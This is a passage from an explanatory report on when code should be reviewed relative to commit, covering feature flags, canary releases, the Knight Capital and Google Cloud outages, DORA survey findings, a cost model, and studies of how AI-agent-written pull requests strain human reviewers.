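2. The shop installs the new version on a few machines that serve 1% of visitors. This is a canary release, named after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. It can reveal a crash or a slowdown, but it doesn't test the new tax rules, because the flag is still off.
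3. If the canary machines behave normally, the shop installs the version everywhere.
4. The developer turns the flag on for staff, and then for 1% of customers.
5. Monitoring software compares those customers with the rest. It might track failed payments, abandoned baskets and the average tax per order.
6. If the figures look right, the developer raises the share in steps to 100%, and later deletes the old calculation and the flag.

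A diagram from DORA makes the same separation between installing code for users and activating it.

If the average tax on an order drops far more than book sales can explain, the developer can turn the flag off within seconds. Without a flag, the shop would have to roll back to the earlier version, which would also remove every other change made since. Either way, someone should then fix or revert the code in trunk. Otherwise the fault will return when the next version goes out or someone turns the flag back on.

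A flag also lets a project commit code first and still review it before anyone uses it. The shop could require a colleague's review before turning the flag on. In the email archives that Rigby's team studied, at least three-quarters of the first replies to commits came within 13 hours, so leaving a flag off for a day would give most of these replies time to arrive.

Flags add risks of their own, since changing one changes what the program does. In May 2025 a configuration change to Google's cloud computing service switched a flag off by mistake, and, according to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025), customers had trouble for 8 hours and 42 minutes. The faulty merges at GitHub in 2026 happened because a feature was on when it should have been off.

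### The exposure arithmetic

A rough formula for the harm from a faulty change is:

harm ≈ users × share exposed × hours to detect and undo × harm per user-hour

Suppose 100,000 people are using the shop at any moment, a fault costs an average of 20 cents per affected user per hour, and the staff need half an hour to notice and undo it. If the faulty change reaches all users, the loss is 100,000 × 100% × 0.5 × $0.20 = $10,000. If it reaches only 1% of them, the loss is $100.

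The saving is often smaller than that, because a fault that affects fewer people can take longer to notice. Suppose the shop handles 100,000 orders an hour, an alarm goes off after 20 wrong orders, and turning off the flag takes another ten minutes.

| Fault | Share exposed | Time until the alarm | Wrong orders by the time the flag is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects every order | 100% | Under a second | About 16,700 |
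| Affects every order | 1% | 72 seconds | About 190 |
| Affects one order in 500 | 100% | 6 minutes | About 53 |
| Affects one order in 500 | 1% | 10 hours | About 20 |

Starting at 1% prevents nearly 99% of the wrong orders from the obvious fault, but only about 60% of those from the rarer one, and only if the shop waits ten hours. If the developer watches for an hour, sees nothing and raises the share to 100%, the canary will have produced about two wrong orders without triggering an alarm.

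The formula also assumes that the damage per affected user per hour is fairly steady, but some programs can do almost unlimited damage from one machine.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, 45 minutes of faulty automated trading cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the US Securities and Exchange Commission's account of what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

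The program at fault took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges to fill them. It still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the program and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if activated.

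In July 2012 Knight added code for a new programme for retail investors at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, an old feature that Knight meant to delete in the same update. The flag would therefore start the new feature on updated servers but Power Peg on any server that had missed the update.

Knight installed the update on a few servers at a time, beginning on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The gradual installation gave little protection, because the exchange's programme didn't begin until 1 August and the new code presumably had no real orders to process before then.

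When the market opened that day, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. In response to 212 customer orders, Knight's program sent millions of orders to the exchanges and traded more than 397 million shares.

While Knight's staff looked for the cause, the program kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, but incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started Power Peg too. The old version had been harmless for years before 1 August only because nothing set the flag. Code that ran without trouble last week may not handle today's data and settings, so this needs checking before a rollback.

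One server in eight was faulty at first, but it could send thousands of orders in response to a single customer order. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of faulty trading. A cap on outgoing orders could have limited the damage whatever the cause. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades were accumulating, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading. It also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

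Knight also had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and no one acted on them.

Code review, before or after the commit, might have caught the reused flag but could not have caught the missed server, because a diff doesn't show where the code was installed. The SEC concluded that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the whole episode. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

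### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

Google had a worldwide outage on 12 June 2025 even though it had a gradual rollout and an off switch ready. Ventrata, whose online checkout was affected, reprints Google's full incident report in its notice *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

Google Cloud uses a program called Service Control to check incoming requests from other software, for example to confirm that a customer has permission and hasn't exceeded a quota. On 29 May Google added a new quota check to the program and installed it region by region. The new code would run only when a certain kind of policy appeared in the database. No such policy appeared during the rollout, so the faulty lines didn't run and each region seemed healthy.

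Two weeks later someone added a policy that contained blank fields. Google had released the Service Control code slowly, but its systems copied the policy to every region within seconds. Service Control tried to read the blank fields, had no code to handle the error, and crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

The engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. They had built the new check with a "red button" to turn it off, and after 40 minutes the button had taken effect everywhere.

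Smaller regions then began to recover. In us-central1, one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they depended on. Programs can avoid this by waiting a random and steadily longer time before each retry, but Service Control didn't. Engineers had to slow the restarts, and the region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

Customers' problems lasted longer than the 40 minutes it took to remove the cause. Kyrala (2025), in *Incident Review*, reports an outage of 2 hours and 56 minutes at GitLab, which hosts software projects. Google (2025) gives a period of about five hours for Gmail and its other office products. The exposure formula must therefore count the time until the service works again, which may be well after somebody presses the button.

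Google's report says that a feature flag would have exposed the problem in staging, a private copy of the system used for testing, but that seems too confident. A flag would have helped if someone had turned it on in staging and tested a policy with blank fields there. It would also have confined the crash to one region if it had still been on only in that region on 12 June. But if Google had turned it on everywhere by then without testing such a policy, the flag would have been useful only as a second off switch.

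Google also promised to copy global data in stages, with time between stages to find problems. That deals more directly with what happened. Another promise was to let requests through when a check itself fails, which would keep customers online but might briefly let some exceed their quotas.

### What a revert leaves behind

Neither company could undo all the consequences by changing its code back. Several kinds of damage outlast the faulty change:

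| What the change did | Why a revert or rollback is not enough |
|---|---|
| Lost data | Someone must restore the data from a backup or collect it again, if either is possible |
| Leaked data | Anyone who copied the data still has it |
| Changed a database | The old code may not work with the new structure |
| Sent payments or made trades | The money or shares now belong to someone else |
| Published a faulty package | People who installed it keep the fault until they upgrade |
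| Became the basis for later work | Other code may now fail without it |

Google's outage left some of its customers with missing data. In a notice titled *Google Cloud services experiencing issues impacting GCS products*, a community manager told users of Google's security products that they might have to resend nearly three hours of data, which they could do only if they still had it (matthewnichols, 2025). In other cases a substitute will do, as when a company replaces leaked passwords, but a company can't replace patients' leaked medical histories.

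Database changes can make a rollback dangerous. Suppose the shop moves customers' addresses from one column to another and deletes the old column in the same release. If the staff roll back an hour later, the earlier version will look for a column that isn't there. They could restore last night's backup, but that would erase today's orders. A safer plan is to add the new column first, write every address to both columns, and delete the old one weeks later, once nobody expects to need the earlier version. Until then, the shop can easily roll back. Reviewers can insist on this order only if they see the change before it runs on the live database.

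Even an ordinary revert gets harder as later work builds on the change. In the merge-queue example, a developer renamed `add_tax` to `price_with_tax`. Reverting the rename that afternoon would have restored the old name without trouble. A month later, a dozen new functions might call `price_with_tax`, and Git could revert the rename without reporting a conflict but break all of them. Chromium had a similar concern when it let developers revert recent commits without prior review but required normal review for reverts of older ones. For CTR, this is a reason to review within hours or days, even when no release is near and no user can be harmed yet.

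### Does formal approval make changes safer?

After an expensive failure, a company may require a senior manager or a committee to approve every significant change. DORA's 2019 survey found that people at organisations with such a process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group for software delivery performance. It found no evidence that the process was associated with fewer failed changes. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book from the same research programme, called approval by an external body "worse than having no change approval process at all", as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

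DORA measured performance by how often a team deploys, how long a commit takes to reach users, how quickly the team restores service after a failure, and what percentage of its changes cause problems. Almost 1,000 people answered questions about their own workplaces. DORA's *Survey Questions* includes the statements they rated about approval, such as "All significant changes must be approved by a senior manager prior to implementation."

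Part of the result follows from how performance was defined. One of the four measures is the time from commit to deployment, which an approval committee that meets weekly will lengthen even if its decisions are excellent. The finding on failed changes is more useful for judging safety, but the survey measured failures only roughly. Respondents estimated their own failure rate by picking a range, and the lowest range was 0 to 15%, so an approval process that cut failures from 14% to 4% would not have changed the answer.

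The survey also can't establish whether heavy approval processes or poor performance came first, because it questioned people at a single point in time. DORA says that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong, so poor performance may well have led to the heavy process in some of them. Old, tightly connected systems could also cause both. DORA checked for differences between industries and found them only in retail, but it found an effect for organisations with 5,000 or more employees, which may also have more committees. Its statistical model was based on correlations, and the link between approvals and performance was significant at a looser threshold (p < 0.05) than most of the others in the model (p < 0.001).

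DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and its sponsors' contacts, and asked them to pass the survey on. It acknowledges that the sample probably leans towards organisations already familiar with its preferred methods. Organisations with careful committees and no interest in those methods, such as some banks, were less likely to take part.

DORA also warns that adding approvals will make matters worse, because teams will release larger batches of changes less often and fail more as a result. This is plausible, since a problem is easier to find among three changes than among three hundred. But the published survey questions cover how often teams deploy, not how much they deploy at once, so the survey didn't measure batch size directly.

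The 2019 results give some support to the idea that teams can be both fast and stable. According to Fowler's summary in *State Of Dev Ops Report*, the best teams deployed many times a day, had failure rates below 15% and recovered within minutes. The weakest took months to deploy a change and weeks to recover, and reported failure rates of 46 to 60%. Light approval could explain the best teams' record, but so could good tests and easily separated systems.

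DORA recommends review by colleagues in place of external approval, and its *Streamlining change approval* says teams should enforce that review "at code check-in time", which amounts to RTC. But DORA's survey did not compare RTC with CTR. DORA asked whether developers pushed code to trunk at least daily and whether managers or outside bodies had to approve changes, but not when colleagues read the code. A team that reviewed every change before commit could therefore have given the same answers as one that committed first and reviewed every change the same evening.

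## When reviewing later costs less: a simulation and a worked comparison

Researchers can't easily isolate the effect of review timing by comparing real teams, because teams that commit first also differ from other teams in size, experience and the software they write. A simulation can avoid this problem by running the same imaginary team under both policies.

### One team, simulated under both policies

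*Comparing pre‐commit reviews and post‐commit reviews using process simulation* (Baum, Kortum and colleagues, 2017) does this with a discrete event simulation. This kind of program keeps a list of upcoming events, such as a developer finishing a task or a customer finding a bug, and jumps from each event to the next. The researchers wanted to know whether, and under what conditions, the order of review and commit makes a practical difference.

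Baum described the set-up and summarised the results in *Timeline for Review before or after code commit, which is better?*, posted on a programmers' question-and-answer site as Tobias B. (2016). The simulated team used Kanban, in which developers take the next task from a shared board whenever they are free. Baum's group varied the number of developers, their skill and other conditions, and compared the two policies after three simulated years.

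The researchers used "review before commit" to mean pull requests. HPI's *Software Reviews*, a set of German university lecture slides, instead counts pull requests as review after commit, because the code is already in version control, even if only on a branch.

| Measure | What the researchers counted | Which policy did better, where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Finished story points, which are a team's own units for the size of a task | CTR in small teams, RTC in large or unskilled ones |
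| Quality | Bugs found by customers | CTR |
| Cycle time | Time from starting a feature to delivering it | CTR, if other tasks had to wait for the review |

The researchers found "many situations with no practically relevant difference" in efficiency and quality, but their abstract doesn't give the proportion.

The result for quality is surprising, since the Apache glossary warns that CTR may let more bugs through. Baum attributes it to other developers acting as "beta-testers". Under CTR they start running a change sooner, so they have more time to find its faults before a customer does. This takes up their time, which may be why RTC becomes more efficient than CTR in larger teams. A bad commit that takes ten minutes from each colleague uses up half an hour in a team of four and six and a half hours in a team of 40.

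Baum advised teams with an established review process not to bother changing it, with two exceptions. A team whose features take too long to deliver should try reviewing after commit, and a team whose developers often run into each other's mistakes should try reviewing before. For teams new to review, Baum suggested CTR if they were small and skilled. He preferred RTC for large teams that can tolerate the delay, for projects that accept patches from outsiders, and for teams that release very often. He also recommended it for teams with lax habits, because a review tool that blocks the commit imposes some discipline.

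There is little evidence for these rules. Baum's group checked the model against industrial data only to a "very limited" degree, because nobody had measured many of its inputs in a real project. Their main check was to show the model to several practitioners. Two of them went through it in detail, one used to reviewing before commit and the other to reviewing after. Baum added that with better data the group would probably not have built a model. The simulation is therefore more useful for finding which conditions matter than for predicting how many bugs a particular team would ship.

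### The cost of one change

A much simpler model can show how those conditions trade off. The one below doesn't come from Baum's group or any other published study, and its figures are invented for illustration. It adds up the average cost of a single change, in minutes of people's time:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the change has a defect | 0.1 |
| *e* | Chance that a review finds the defect | 0.5 |
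| *k* | Cost of a review | 20 |
| *w* | Cost of waiting for a review before commit | 30 |
| *u* | Cost of undoing a defect found after commit | 120 |
| *H* | Cost of a defect that escapes to users | 2,400 |
| *q* | Review coverage under CTR | varies |

The model assumes that RTC reaches every change and that reviewers find defects equally well under both policies. It omits the time an author spends correcting a defect before commit.

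Under RTC, every change costs a review and a wait. A defect then escapes if there is one and the reviewer misses it:

RTC = *k* + *w* + *p*(1 − *e*)*H*

Under CTR nobody waits, and only a share *q* of changes costs a review. If a reviewer finds a defect, someone has to undo the change. If the reviewer misses it, or nobody reviews the change, it escapes:

CTR = *qk* + *p*[*qeu* + (1 − *qe*)*H*]

Subtracting one from the other shows that CTR costs less when

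*w* + (1 − *q*)*k* > *pe*[*qu* + (1 − *q*)*H*]

The left side is what CTR saves, which is all of the waiting plus the skipped reviews. The right side is what it adds. Here *pe* is 0.05, so a review would find a defect in one change out of 20. Under CTR that defect adds *u* if someone reviews the change, and *H* if nobody does.

| Average cost per change | RTC | CTR, every change reviewed | CTR, half reviewed |
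|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Waiting | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Undoing | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Escaped defects | 120 | 120 | 180 |
| Total | 170 | 146 | 193 |

Compared with review-then-commit, CTR saves 30 minutes and adds 6 minutes when reviewers read every change, but saves 40 minutes and adds 63 minutes when they read only half. The two policies take the same total time when reviewers read about 74% of the changes.

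Escaped defects account for most of the total in all three columns. Even under RTC, reviewers miss half the defects in this example. Raising their detection rate from 50% to 60% would save 24 minutes per change, the same as switching to CTR with perfect coverage.

### How much coverage CTR needs

The break-even coverage changes a great deal with the cost of waiting and the cost of an escape. With the other values unchanged, CTR costs less than RTC if reviewers read more than this share of the changes:

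| Cost of waiting | *H* = 1,200 (20 hours) | *H* = 2,400 (40 hours) | *H* = 24,000 (400 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% | 96% | 99.7% |
| 30 minutes | 29% | 74% | 98% |
| 60 minutes | Any coverage | 43% | 95% |

If an escaped defect costs 400 hours, a CTR team has to review almost every change. For a program that only its authors use, *H* may be small. If *H* is below 1,000 minutes and the waiting cost is 30 minutes, CTR costs less at any coverage. A later review is still worth doing if *H* is above 520 minutes, because it then saves more on average than the 20 minutes it takes.

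The thirty minutes assumed for *w* is the working time lost to the delay, not the length of the delay. A typical RTC review in the open-source archives lasted a day or two, but an author who starts another task in the meantime may lose only the time it takes to remember the old one and merge it with newer code. If three colleagues can't begin their own work until the change is in trunk, the same delay might waste a day of work. Baum's group found longer cycle times under RTC in this situation. For an urgent fix, *w* also includes the harm to people still running the broken version.

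Waiting probably delays busy projects more than quiet ones. Shen (2023), in *The Why When What and How*, simulated a related choice in automated testing, in which a project avoids some waiting by relying on predicted test results but has to deal with defective commits when a prediction is wrong. Predictions reduced the time spent by up to 36.8%, and projects with more frequent commits benefited more. The simulation measured time, so it is weak evidence about the damage from defects that reach users.

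If every change is reviewed and faults are caught while still confined to trunk, CTR remains cheaper until the cost of undoing a fault, *u*, reaches 600 minutes. Apache's reviewers typically replied within hours, which left plenty of time before the next release. But a company that deploys trunk every hour may find a defect only after charging customers the wrong amount, and a rollback won't return their money. In that case *u* is close to *H*. If both are 2,400 minutes, CTR saves 30 minutes per change but adds 120, even when every change is reviewed.

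The defect rate is the other reason to be careful about who may commit before review. At 90% coverage, CTR no longer costs less than RTC once more than about 18% of changes are defective. This fits Baum's finding that RTC suited unskilled teams, though the simulation may have produced that result for other reasons.

### When the assumptions fail

Reviewers may not find defects equally well under both policies. If review after commit found 40% of them instead of 50%, CTR with full coverage would take about 169 minutes instead of 146, almost the same as RTC. Apache's CTR reviews found 26% fewer issues than its RTC reviews. If missed defects explained that whole gap, the detection rate would fall from 50% to 37%, and CTR would take about 176 minutes, more than RTC. If the gap came from better code, CTR would still take less time than RTC.

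Baum's beta-testers, the colleagues who use a change early, have the opposite effect. Suppose that, because the change reaches them earlier, they find one in 20 of the defects that a reviewer missed and that would otherwise have escaped. With full coverage, this saves nearly six minutes per change after subtracting the time spent undoing those defects.

The assumption that RTC gets every change reviewed also overstates its benefit, since reviewers approve some changes without reading them. If reviewers read only half the changes carefully under either policy, RTC prevents no more escapes than CTR. It saves 3 minutes of undoing per change but adds 30 minutes of waiting. In this model, RTC is worth the delay mainly when it makes people do reviews they would otherwise skip.

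CTR doesn't have to rely on volunteers, though. A later study from Baum's group, *An Industrial Case Study on Shrinking Code Review Changesets through Remark Prediction* (2018), describes a software company that reviews code after commit but organises the reviews by ticket, the record of a task. Each ticket usually has one reviewer, and certain modules require two. Anyone on the team can review any change, but the least experienced people usually don't review alone. Such a company may well have much higher coverage than a mailing list where people read what interests them.

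It also matters which changes go unread. Suppose reviewers read half the changes and the average defect rate is still 10%:

| Defect rate in reviewed changes | Defect rate in unread changes | What CTR saves | What CTR adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 2% | 40 | 17 |
| 10% | 10% | 40 | 63 |
| 2% | 18% | 40 | 109 |

In the first row, reviewers skip spelling corrections and read the password code, and CTR does clearly better even at a coverage that would otherwise be too low. In the last row, they read the easy changes and leave the obscure ones to somebody else. A team could therefore gain more by choosing well which changes to review than by reading a few more of them, which is the reasoning behind Meta's risk scores. A manager can't tell from coverage alone which row the team is in.

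Finally, in the model, the only benefit of a review is finding defects. Kudrjavets and Rastogi cite data from Microsoft in which about 15% of reviewers' comments indicated a possible defect. Some of the other comments were surely trivial, but others may have made the code clearer or taught the author something. If those benefits were worth 20 minutes per review, enough to offset the reviewer's time, the break-even coverage would rise from 74% to 79%. The rise is modest because escaped defects take more time than reading does in this example.

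### More changes than reviews

In the model so far, a team can choose its coverage, but a team with too few reviewers doesn't have that choice. Suppose its developers write 40 changes a day and have time for only 25 reviews.

Under RTC, 25 changes enter trunk each day and the backlog grows by 15. After a five-day week, 75 changes are waiting, which is three days of reviewing. After four weeks there are 300, and if reviewers take the oldest first, a change submitted that evening will wait 12 working days. The working time lost to waiting can't stay at 30 minutes for long, because authors will forget the details and trunk will change in the meantime.

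Under CTR, all 40 changes enter trunk and reviewers read 25 of them, so coverage is 62.5%. If the time lost to waiting stayed at its original level, RTC would lose about 11 fewer minutes per change than CTR. But RTC's queue keeps growing, so the average time lost to waiting will eventually exceed 41 minutes, and beyond that point CTR loses less time per change.

Delays get long even before reviewers fall behind. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, changes arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length. The average time from submission to approval, in working days, is then 1 divided by the team's spare capacity, which is the number of reviews it can do in a day minus the number of changes that arrive. If 40 changes arrive each day, the average delay is a tenth of a working day for a team that can do 50 reviews, and half a working day for a team that can do 42.

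Switching to CTR removes the queue of authors waiting for review, but the same 15 changes a day still go unreviewed. On the original figures, reviews would have found defects in an average of 0.75 of those changes a day. The team loses 30 hours if those defects escape, whereas reading the 15 changes would take five hours and undoing the defects another hour and a half. The team would gain far more by finding the five hours a day for review than by changing its policy.

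The team could find time for more reviews by writing fewer changes. If a change takes two hours to write, writing three fewer a day would free six hours, enough for 18 more reviews. The team could then do 43 reviews a day and would have only 37 changes to review. This works only if the people who stop writing can review their colleagues' changes. At the company in Baum's case study almost anyone could, but for many patches FreeBSD's developers struggled to find even one suitable expert.

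Another way is to make each review shorter. In the same case study, the researchers trained a model on past reviews to predict which parts of a change reviewers could skip. Skipping those parts would have spared reviewers 23% of the changed lines of Java code and lost about 1% of their remarks. If review time fell in proportion, 25 reviews a day would become about 32, still short of 40. Much of the saving came from simple rules about syntax, and some of the company's developers opposed the idea.

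Reviewers under pressure may read faster, and their workload seems to affect which patches get through. *Modeling Cognitive Workload in Open Source Communities via Simulation* describes simulations of the Linux kernel's mailing list that predicted reverted patches better when they included reviewers' mental load. In the example, 25 reviews of 20 minutes take 500 minutes, which would allow 12.5 minutes for each of 40 changes. If the chance of finding a defect fell from 50% to 30% as a result, reviewers would find 1.2 defects a day instead of 1.25. The backlog would disappear and every change would have a recorded approval, but slightly more defects would reach users than if reviewers had spent 20 minutes on each of 25 changes and left 15 unread.

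## What agent-written code does to reviewers

One software company had a shortage of reviewers like the one in the worked example. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked several hundred engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

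By that April the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of these pull requests as written by AI. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers hadn't met the target just by cutting the same work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues treat the increase as an upper bound, because the company didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories, where the gains were largest.

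### How the company's reviewers kept up

The company as a whole opened 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle on average.

| Type of review | Share of pull requests before | Share by the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
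| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. These approvals are as hard to interpret as unanswered commits at Apache.

The number of pull requests tripled, so the percentages alone don't show how the counts changed. If all the earlier figures describe the same period, then for every 100 pull requests the company used to have, it later had 310. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99.

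Waiting times peaked in 2025, when one pull request in ten took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. That figure fell in 2026 because more pull requests were merged without a written human comment, not because people were reviewing faster. For pull requests that did get one, the same figure had peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73, compared with 63 before the surge.

He and colleagues also compared each author's AI-labelled pull requests with that author's other pull requests from the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merge and drew about 9% more human comments, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision.

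### Why flat revert rates don't prove flat defect rates

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. They take these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out a slower one.

A revert rate counts only the defective changes that somebody noticed and chose to revert. In an invented example, a company makes 1,000 changes a month, 50 of them defective. Its staff notice 40 of the defects, revert 20 and repair the other 20 with new commits. A year later it makes 2,000 changes a month, 200 of them defective. The staff notice 100, revert 40 and repair 60. The defect rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, but reverts are still 2% of changes, because the staff notice a smaller share of defects and revert a smaller share of those they notice. Both shifts are plausible,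 since people who read less code notice fewer defects, and an agent makes it easy to write a correction instead of reverting.

At the company in the study, the number of bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use at its April 2026 level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes could be for faulty AI-written code or for old bugs that developers finally had time to address. He et al. had no bug reports that would settle this.

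The researchers also checked whether authors had to repair their own AI-written changes. In the week after merging one, an author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so the difference mostly shows that these authors were busier. The check misses repairs by colleagues, faults that surface after two weeks and faults nobody has found. Small effects are also hard to detect, because authors opened a bug fix within a week of nearly half of all changes.

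### Agents' pull requests in public repositories

Much of the research on agents in open source draws on *AIDev* (2026), a collection of 932,791 agent-written pull requests from 116,211 GitHub repositories. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that the data doesn't separate agents that worked alone from those that a person had called in.

Projects accept agent-written pull requests less often than people's, according to the studies summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counts 11,048 closed agent pull requests in repositories with at least 500 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). Maintainers merged 61% of them. *VeeReview* (2026) cites an earlier study in which projects rejected 46% of agents' bug fixes. Contributors' inexperience can't easily explain the whole difference. Newcomers might send more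 of the agent-written changes, and their patches tend to fare worse, but projects also merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than the same developers' own work in the same projects.

A rejection doesn't always mean the code was bad. In a sample of rejected agent pull requests that researchers read, the main reasons were abandonment by reviewers, duplication of other work, and failed builds or tests. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) puts abandonment alone at 38% of rejections. He also describes a study of 33,707 agent pull requests in which about 28% merged almost instantly, while agents tended to drop out once a reviewer gave subjective feedback. Review effort therefore falls very unevenly on reviewers.

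*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) measured review effort in 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code, from 300 projects. People exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over agent-written code than over human-written code. But only 6,519 of the conversations involved people reviewing an agent's code, and the data exclude changes that nobody commented on.

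Many agent changes get no review, according to research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). The people who do take part are often steering the agent, not checking its code independently. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at review in public repositories from 224 AI organisations. A person other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific people caused it. For a group the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%. But it was only about 50% for such people in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can't be the whole explanation.

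Apache lets the people it trusts most commit code without prior review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found nearly the opposite for AI-assisted changes in open-source projects. Projects approved these changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from contributors with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. Those contributors may have taken on simpler tasks, but they are also the least likely to notice that an agent has misunderstood the code.

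There is less evidence about later repair. A study cited by He and colleagues found that agent-written code had higher churn, meaning that developers changed it again more often. Those changes will include both repairs and ordinary work on new code.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to merge

An agent's change can pass its tests and still not be good enough to merge. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 agent-written changes, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives a model a real bug report and then tests its fix.

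The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by this figure, so an agent whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agent changes that passed the tests. Some of these failed to solve the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

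METR doesn't conclude that agents can't pass review. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, as a human contributor normally can, but the maintainers had agreed to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the proportion may well differ for current models. The study still shows why a project that lets agents commit as soon as the tests pass would take in code its maintainers don't want.

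### Vendors' figures and the DORA reports

Companies that sell software for measuring or reviewing code report larger effects. Faros AI collected data on 22,000 developers and compared periods of low and high AI use. According to Osmani's summary, in the periods of high use the median review took 441.5% longer, the ratio of incidents to pull requests was 242.7% higher, and pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3%. Osmani warns that Faros sells into this market. Michaela Greiler, who trains companies in code review, also notes in *When Agentic Coding Breaks Code Review* that commercial incentives, the choice of customers and the choice of measures can all affect such figures.

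The 31% rise in unreviewed changes is especially hard to use. Neither writer gives the starting level, and Greiler describes it as a rise in the number of such pull requests, not in their share. If the total had tripled, as it did at He's company, the unreviewed share would have fallen by more than half.

The review times Osmani reports are also puzzling, because the median rose more than fivefold while the average only about doubled. Either short reviews lengthened much more than long ones, or the two figures measure different things. Elapsed time is a poor measure of how long anyone spent reading. The incident ratio depends on what each company records as an incident, and that may change as the company adopts new tools.

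Greiler also cites Salesforce, where the amount of code grew by about 30% and pull requests regularly exceeded 1,000 changed lines. The time spent reviewing the largest ones levelled off or fell. Salesforce took this as a sign that reviewers could no longer engage properly with every change. That interpretation fits the growth in silent approvals at He's company.

DORA, the research programme behind the 2019 findings on formal approval, still associates higher AI use with less stable delivery in organisations that lack strong feedback and controls, according to Greiler. DORA's 2025 report put AI adoption at 90%, as He and colleagues note, leaving few teams without AI for comparison. The association also doesn't show that AI use causes the instability, because a team with an unstable system and a long list of bugs may have turned to AI for help.

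### Overloaded reviewers and careless authors

Greiler distinguishes two ways review breaks down. In one, which she calls surrender, reviewers still think review is important but can't keep up. They stop asking for smaller changes, approve code they haven't properly read, or let it in unreviewed. This can happen even when every author is careful, because reviewers still need time to work out what each change is for.

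Greiler calls it exploitation when authors pass their own work on to the reviewer. For example, a developer might paste a ticket into an agent, glance at the result and open a pull request. The reviewer then has to find out whether the code solves the problem at all, which the author should have done first. Osmani quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Greiler adds that reviewers can feel exploited by a careful author too, because they have no reliable way to see what the author checked. A summary written by the agent doesn't help much.

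The two failures need different remedies. A team can relieve overload by finding more time for review or writing fewer changes, but extra reviewers won't make authors check their own work. Each failure also makes the other worse, since people withdraw from reviewing when they feel they are doing somebody else's job.

Greiler bases the distinction on her consulting and on developers' comments, not on a count of cases. Company records can't easily provide a count, because an exhausted reviewer and a resentful one may both click "approve" and write nothing. Gergely reports similar anecdotes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, in which some developers now approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments, while colleagues who still review carefully feel overloaded.

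### What AI reviewers find

Relying on an AI reviewer is safe only if it finds most of the serious faults. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this with bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it, then asked an AI agent to review that pull request without telling it that there was a bug.

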